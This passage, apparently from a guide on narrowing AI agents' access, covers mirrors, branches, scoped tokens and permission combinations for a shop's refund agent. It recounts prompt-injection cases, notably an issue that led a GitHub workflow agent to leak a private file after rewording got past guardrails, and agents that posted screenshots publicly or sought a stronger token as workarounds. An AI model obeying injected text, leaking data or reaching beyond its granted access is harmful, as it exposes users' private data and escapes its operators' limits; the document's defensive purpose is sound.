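An agent that finds a mistake in a mirror can't correct it there. Suppose the agent that investigates returned lamps discovers that 412 orders have the wrong supplier code. The shop could give it temporary permission to write to production, but someone would then have to trust all 412 changes in advance. A branch lets people see the changes first:

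1. A program creates a branch of the mirror, and the agent changes the 412 codes there.
2. An automatic check confirms that only the supplier code changed, and only on orders for that lamp.
3. A member of staff looks at the differences and approves them.
4. A program that the agent can't control applies the approved changes to production. It skips any order whose supplier code is no longer the one the agent saw.

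The branch should start from the mirror, because a branch of production would let the agent read everything in production. The condition in step 4 matters because production keeps changing during the review. If the program replaced the live table with the agent's version, the shop would lose every order that had come in since.

Bauplan, a company that sells a data platform for analysis, has built a system of this kind. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly by Bauplan staff, describes how agents work on branches while people review and publish the results. Publishing updates all the affected tables at once, so nobody sees a mixture of old and new data, and users can reverse a published change. The system creates 95% of branches within about 80 milliseconds and handles hundreds of thousands of new ones a week. Only about one in 10,000 attempts to merge a branch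 conflicts with somebody else's change. The conflict rate wouldn't be the same for a shop, because programs produce Bauplan's tables, while customers and staff change a shop's orders all day.

*Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) describes the same division of labour for repairs, with an automatic verifier checking the agent's work before a person gives final approval. Tagliabue and Greco, both also at Bauplan, built a prototype in which agents repaired broken data-processing programs on branches (*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, 2025). The arrangement worked in this demonstration, but the safety of the result depends on how much the checks cover.

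Sheng and colleagues found a case where their safeguards fail. A run stops halfway and leaves a branch with one updated table and two old ones. A second agent starts a new branch from there, completes its work successfully and merges the result, so the half-finished update reaches production. They discovered this with a formal model of the system, which is precise enough for software to search for contradictions. Forbidding agents to branch from other branches would prevent it, but they are reluctant to do so because such branches are useful. A simpler rule would be to forbid branching from a failed run.

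They also expect human review to become the bottleneck. If agents produced 60 proposals a day and each took five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take five hours. The automatic check should reject as many bad proposals as it can before a person sees them, and the shop should group similar changes, as with the 412 codes.

Agents that try thousands of alternatives need faster branching than most databases offer. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on tasks that repeatedly create a branch, change it and evaluate the result. None supported all the tasks at a realistic scale. Neon read data with almost no slowdown, but took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Either would probably be fast enough for a team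 that needs a few branches a day.

An agent can't test a payment on a branch. It could add a refund to the branch's refunds table, but no money would move and the bank wouldn't respond. Refunds have to go through the order service, one at a time.

### Tasks that suit mirrors

Mirrors are best for work that involves a lot of reading and tolerates some delay, most clearly analysis. Liu and colleagues found that letting agents make more attempts at a question raised their success rate by between 14% and 70%, and that much of this work was repetitive. On a mirror, an agent can run hundreds of queries without disturbing customers or needing approval for each one.

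Regular reports can be easier to produce from a snapshot than from live data. If the agent computes January's refunds in the morning and breaks them down by product in the afternoon, the figures will agree because the data hasn't changed in between. Search also works well, as long as the export program removes what users shouldn't find. An employee looking up how the shop handled earlier complaints about glass lampshades doesn't need data from the past 15 minutes.

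A copy lets an agent reproduce an error for debugging without causing it again in production. *BranchBench* gives the example of a database in which, after 1,000 transactions, the number of items recorded for an order doesn't match the items themselves. The agent takes an earlier, correct copy, replays the first 500 transactions on a branch and checks for the error. If it appears, the agent goes back and replays only the first 250, and so on. About ten branches are enough to find the transaction responsible. But if an unusual character in a customer's name causes the error, the error won't appear in a masked copy that replaces names with codes.

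A mirror is the wrong choice when an agent needs up-to-the-minute data, as in selling the last lamp in stock or stopping a fraud in progress. It also adds little when an agent needs only a few lookups that an existing service already provides. For ordinary complaints, the refund agent can read orders through the order service, so a mirror wouldn't justify the expense of a second server or the work of updating an export program whenever the tables change. The mirror is more useful for the agent that investigates returned lamps, which would otherwise need either dozens of approvals a day or full access to production.

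## Choosing and combining the four methods

Each of the four methods narrows a different aspect of an agent's access, so an operator can combine them. The table compares each with the full access of the shop's service account.

| | Full access | Scoped OAuth grant | Delegated identity | Just-in-time elevation | Read-only curated mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Nothing | Which operations the agent can call | Whose records it can reach | How long it can act | Which data it can see, and all writes |
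| What it leaves open | Everything | Every record the operation covers | Whatever the person may do | Any misuse while the access lasts | Disclosure of the data in the copy |
| Freshness | Live | Live | Live | Live | As of the last refresh |
| Delay | None | One consent, then almost none | A token exchange | Seconds with a rule, minutes or hours with a person | None, unless the agent needs data the copy lacks |
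| Engineering work | One credential | A service that offers separate operations | Matching people to records in every system | A system that issues access, and rules for approval | A second database and an export program |
| How a task fails when access is too narrow | It doesn't | The service refuses a call | The record belongs to a colleague's customer | Access ends halfway, or the approver is away | The answer is wrong and no error appears |

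Permission for a single transaction is a stricter kind of scoped grant that also limits which record an operation can touch, but the agent's program needs a new token before each write.

A missing scope is easier to notice than missing data in a mirror. When an agent lacks a scope, the order service refuses the call and can log which scope was missing, so the shop can fix the problem the same day. If the shop leaves the refunds table out of an analyst's mirror, her agent can still add up the sales and report a total that is too high, without any error. The mirror should therefore include a list of what the shop left out.

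The choice can start with what the agent has to change. An agent that changes nothing can work on a mirror, or with read-only scopes if it needs live data. For an agent that writes, scopes should limit the operations, and single-transaction permission is worth adding if one wrong argument could do serious damage. Delegated identity helps when the people who use the agent have different rights, and elevation helps when the agent needs a permission only rarely.

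### Permissions that are unsafe together

If an agent can read private files, read messages from strangers and post in public, a stranger's message can lead it to post the files, even though each permission may be reasonable on its own. Willison calls this combination of permissions the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

An authority footprint counts operations one at a time, so it doesn't reveal which combinations are dangerous. A list of allowed permissions has the same weakness. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent may read sensitive data or publish, but not both. Both permissions would be on the list, so checking each one separately would allow the agent to do both.

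In July 2026, the security company Noma Security demonstrated such a leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an agent in response to events in a code repository. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes a workflow that started when an issue (a bug report or request) was assigned. The agent read the issue and posted a comment in reply, and it could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Noma wrote an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive and contained instructions for the agent. The agent then copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change of wording got past them.

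By default, the agent's tools can read only the current repository and public ones, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*. To read other private repositories, the agent needs an additional token, which the owner can restrict to selected repositories or extend to all of them. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) therefore calls the workflow misconfigured. That is fair, but the mistake is easy to make because an agent that answers questions about a project may well need to read its private code.

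In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warned that a misled agent could leak secrets this way, by putting them in public issues and comments. GitHub had put the agent behind a firewall, but a firewall can't stop a leak through a comment that the workflow is supposed to post.

The operator can't rely on the model to notice the attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 ordinary requests, each with five injected instructions. On average, the attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases when the agent decided one step at a time, and in 79.05% when it planned first. Those attacks were carefully crafted, so ordinary attempts would probably succeed less often. Microsoft (2026) has observed attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors.

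Removing any one of the three permissions breaks the combination.

| What the operator removes | How to do it in a GitHub workflow | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Give it a token for the public repository only | Answer questions that depend on private code |
| Untrusted text | Hide issues written by strangers | Sort strangers' bug reports |
| Publication | Have a person review each comment first | Reply at once |

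For an agent that sorts bug reports, removing the private data is usually best, because nobody has to judge each message. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that can hide text written by people the project doesn't trust from the agent, which suits an agent that works only for the project's own members. Review before publication suits slower work. At GitHub, the ten-person Aspire team uses an agent to draft documentation when the product changes, and experts review the drafts.

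The permissions have to stay separate even after access expires, because the agent retains what it has read. In an illustrative simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, an injected instruction told an agent to collect private code and publish it. Their limit on combining permissions still blocked publication after the permission to read the code had expired. The same limit would block a developer who wants to move private code into a public repository, so she would need an exception.

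Guidance differs on how strictly to separate untrusted text from an agent's access. The strictest rule, relayed by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is that an agent should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Parkinson and colleagues adopt, forbids only combining all three of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to change or send things. Microsoft treats a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and also has secrets, tools that read files or a channel to the outside.

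If the agent can answer strangers, David C's rule is safer, because the reply can contain only data the stranger is already allowed to see. If the agent can't send or change anything itself, the Rule of Two is probably enough, and it leaves the agent far more useful.

### A personal mail assistant

A mail assistant should have a scoped grant to read messages and write drafts, but not to send or delete. Access to private mail, messages from anyone and the ability to send are risky in combination. The assistant needs the first to be useful and can't prevent the second, so sending is the easiest to remove. The owner checks each draft and sends it herself, which takes a few seconds. If the mail service covers drafting and sending with one scope, a program between the agent and the service has to block sending.

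The same grant would have prevented the unrequested deletions in Zhang and colleagues' opening example. If the owner later wants the assistant to confirm appointments without asking her, she can let it send fixed-wording replies to people in her address book.

Delegated identity adds little here, since the assistant works for one person and can open only her mailbox. A mirror would create a second store of private mail and might miss a message that arrived a minute ago.

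### A business analyst's agent

An analyst's agent should work on a curated mirror, since last night's data is usually recent enough. If analysts have different rights, the mirror should also check which analyst the agent is working for. A daily limit on rows helps contain a mistake.

The agent shouldn't be able to send email or open web pages, because complaints in the mirror may contain hidden instructions. Zhou and Zhang add that permission to read data doesn't include permission to pass it to another service. If the agent uses an outside company to draw its charts, the shop has to approve that disclosure separately.

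Sometimes the analyst will need a column that the mirror lacks. Waiting a day for someone to add it is annoying but rarely does much harm. She shouldn't get a production login for these exceptions, because her agent could then use it for everything.

### A coding agent

A coding agent should be able to change files and run tests freely in an isolated environment with invented data. Outside that environment, it needs a token that covers one repository and lets it propose changes but not publish them. A person reviews each change before it goes live. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can already issue tokens that expire after an hour and are limited to named repositories and permissions.

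Agents with wider access have published internal material without any attacker involved. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the research team Glow Labs found screenshots from developers at more than 300 organizations. The developers had asked agents to prove that a user interface change worked. GitHub accepts images for code reviews only through a browser, but the agents worked from the command line, so some of them posted the screenshots in public repositories instead. At one large manufacturer, the agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and uploaded a utility company's billing records.

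A token limited to the company's repository, with no permission to create others, would have blocked that route. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, where a company's controls may not reach, so the developer should also keep her personal credentials out of the agent's environment.

The company should also give agents a private place to upload screenshots. The agents used public repositories because they couldn't attach images the normal way, much as the PocketOS agent looked for a stronger token when its own credential failed. If an operator removes broad access without providing narrow access, the agent can't finish the task or will look for a workaround.

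### An agent repairing a live outage

Suppose the shop's checkout stops working on a Friday evening and the shop loses £100 of sales a minute. The agent should always be able to read logs and metrics. For repairs, the shop should define elevations in advance and choose the approver for each according to how much damage the action could do.

A rule can immediately grant permission to restart the checkout or return it to yesterday's version, because an engineer can undo either. Deleting data or changing the database's structure should wait for approval from the engineer on call. If she takes five minutes to answer, the delay costs £500. If a disaster costs £500,000, the delay is worth it when she prevents more than one disaster per 1,000 requests. A restart probably causes such a disaster far less often than that.

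An agent might use a mirror to look for the cause, but it can't repair anything through one. The elevation system must also work when the rest of the shop's systems don't. If it depends on the database that has failed, nobody can approve the repair. The shop therefore needs an emergency account for its engineers that the agent can't reach.

### An unattended nightly job

Nobody is awake to approve the agent's requests at night, so the shop has to set the limits beforehand. The job should run under its own identity, with a few scopes that never change and a credential that expires after an hour, the time the job usually takes. It also needs a limit on what it can do in total each night, such as 60 refunds or £3,000. Anything beyond that should wait for approval in the morning.

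For many nightly jobs, the shop should first ask whether it needs an agent. Joan's job refunds late deliveries, and an ordinary program can find those by comparing two dates. The shop could let that program issue the refunds and use an agent only to summarise the day's complaints from the mirror, so the agent would need no write access.

The shop should also send an alert when a run doesn't finish, or it may learn from new complaints that the refunds have stopped.

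### The refund agent

The refund agent can use all four methods if the shop already has a mirror for investigating returned lamps. Joan's broken-lamp complaint then goes through these steps:

1. Joan signs in, and the agent receives access to the mirror in her name. The mirror returns only the records of her 5,000 customers.
2. The customer was signed in when she complained, so the shop's software knows who she is. It gives the agent the complaint and her customer code.
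3. The agent finds order 8841 on the mirror, checks the price and the delivery date, and fills in a short form with the order number, the amount and a reason from a fixed list.
4. An ordinary program confirms that the order belongs to this customer. It then requests a token for one refund of at most £40 on order 8841. The token names Joan and the agent, and it expires after five minutes.
5. A credential broker presents the token to the order service, so the model never sees it. The order service checks the live records for an earlier refund, confirms that the customer is Joan's, and pays.
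6. The shop sends a standard message to the email address in the customer's account.

The next table counts what Joan's agent can do. It assumes that 60% of her customers have ordered in the past 24 months, as in the whole shop, and that she receives an equal share of the 20,000 complaints.

| | With the service account | With the combined limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tables the agent can read | 60, live | 8, as masked copies |
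| Customers whose orders it can read | 200,000 | About 3,000, without names |
| Operations | 120 | 9 (8 reads and one refund) |
| Customers it can refund during one task | 200,000 | 1 |
| Most it can wrongly refund during one task | £10 million | £40 |
| Hours a week in which it can read | 168 | 40, while Joan is at work |
| Hours a week in which it can refund | 168 | Less than 1 |

The combined refund time for all 40 employees is about 32 hours a week, but at any moment each token covers only one order.

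The agent will sometimes lack a record it needs, such as the payment for a gift. If that happens in one complaint in twenty, Joan has to help about 25 times a year. That is little extra work for such a reduction in the largest possible loss.

The main remaining risk is a false complaint, which passes every check if the order is the customer's own and nobody has refunded it. If 3% of complaints were false and the shop paid them all at £50 each, it would lose £30,000 a year. Narrower permissions wouldn't prevent this, so the shop would need evidence of damage or a limit on how often one customer can claim.

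The form in step 3 and the standard message in step 6 also keep the agent from leaking other customers' data. The agent reads a stranger's text in the same session as 3,000 other customers' orders, so it shouldn't write to that stranger freely. If the shop later wants personal replies, a new session should write them, with access only to the complaining customer's own orders. The first session mustn't pass any notes to the new one, because they could contain other customers' data.

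A bug in the order service, the broker or the export program could also expose as much as the old service account did, because all three still have broad access.

### When a call returns new access

The refund agent's calls return records and receipts, but other agents make calls that return a new resource, which may give them more authority than the call did.

Suppose a coding agent may spend $20 on one test server. It buys one from a cloud company, and the price, payment and token are all in order. But the server comes with an identity that can administer the whole account. The agent can run a program on the server and gain access that nobody meant to grant. Zhu and Wang point out that the record of the purchase can look the same whether or not the server is harmless. A system that checks only the purchase can't tell the difference.

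They propose that the agent shouldn't be able to use a new resource until a separate program has examined it. Acquiring one takes six steps:

1. The agent proposes the purchase, and a program checks whether the task allows it.
2. The program reserves the money or other allowance, so that two requests can't both spend it.
3. It sends the request to the provider.
4. It puts whatever comes back in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
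5. It asks the provider what the resource can actually do.
6. It compares the answer with the task's limits, together with everything else the agent has acquired. If the resource fits, the agent gets a reference to it, and the program checks every later use. The agent never receives the provider's credential.

Checking the total in step 6 catches problems that a spending limit misses. An agent allowed one free account might register four under different names. It might also return a purchase for a refund but keep the password that came with it.

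In Zhu and Wang's tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, 18 requests went through MCP to Docker, a tool that runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless requests finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without permission. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, so the results show that the design does what they intended. Step 5 is harder because it depends on each provider describing fully and truthfully what it has delivered. If the description is incomplete, the program has to refuse the resource.

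A small company can get much of the benefit more simply. Amazon's cloud service requires one permission to launch a server and another to attach an identity to it, and Google's has a similar rule. If the company withholds the second permission, the agent can launch only servers with no special access. The company should also withhold any permission to create tokens or accounts, even a narrow one, because the agent could use it to gain other permissions.

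None of these methods limits a credential that the agent obtains elsewhere, and such credentials aren't rare. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, a security company, found 2,539 passwords, keys and other secrets in public copies of one settings file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had saved them there when developers approved a command containing a secret and chose not to be asked again.

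### When full access is defensible

Full access makes sense when nothing the agent can reach is worth protecting. The shop could generate 200,000 invented customers and their orders, and let a coding agent read, change and delete all of them. If rebuilding this database costs £20 and full access saves £5 on each task, full access saves money overall as long as the agent destroys the data in fewer than one task in four.

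The data must be invented or already public. A masked copy of the customers table doesn't qualify, because purchases can still identify people. The environment must also have no network connection to a real system and no credentials for one, unlike the machine PocketOS's agent ran on.

The shop can also use an invented database to find out what access an agent needs. It can run a few hundred typical tasks there with full access, record the operations the agent uses, and write a narrow grant from that record. Someone should still review the list of operations, because the agent may have used a broad tool when a narrower one would have worked.

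Full access to production is much harder to justify. The owner of a hobby project on one server, with backups elsewhere and no data about other people, can reasonably accept the risk, but the shop can't because its customers would bear much of the loss. Even during an outage, the agent needs broad authority only over the part that has failed, not over unrelated systems such as payroll.

### What narrow access costs in failed tasks

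Access limits can also block legitimate work, and researchers have measured this problem mainly in simulations. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) compared two systems that restrict agents, using a benchmark with 52 tools. On tasks that needed two tools, IsolateGPT, which keeps tools apart, wrongly flagged 18.31% as suspicious, often because one tool legitimately used another's results. The paper's own system, SEAgent, flagged none. The difference suggests that much of the problem comes from the design of the rules, though the researchers were testing their own system and adapted the tasks for the comparison.

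A refusal does less harm if the agent has another way to finish the task. *APPA* (2026) restricts where information can go and, after a refusal, guides the agent towards a permitted route, such as asking several people to authorize the step. Its tests included 20 simulated multi-step corporate workflows, and it reports that no attack succeeded and agents stayed useful.

PAuth's 29 questions per 100 tasks can't be compared directly with the 1.7% of harmless calls that ConLeash stopped, because the first figure is a rate per task and the second is a rate per call. If an agent makes 20 calls in a task and a system stops 1.7% of them at random, about 29% of tasks will be interrupted at least once.

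Training a model to use less authority may avoid some refusals. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model this way and tested it on 400 further tasks. The rate at which it exceeded the necessary authority fell by 6.99 percentage points, and it kept its earlier abilities. They recommend such training in addition to enforced limits, since a trained model can still make the wrong choice.

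No published figures from live deployments appear to compare how many tasks succeed under narrow and full access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, found few documented deployments that could reliably trace each action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated and let them contest it afterwards. An operator therefore has to measure how much narrow access lowers its own agent's task success rate.

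The shop could test its assumption before it changes anything. It handles about 1,700 complaints a month and records which customer, order and payment each one involved. A program can replay a month of these complaints against the new rules and count the legitimate requests the rules would have refused. If it finds 85, or one in twenty, the shop's assumption was right. If it finds 500, the shop should find the rule that caused most of these refusals and widen it.
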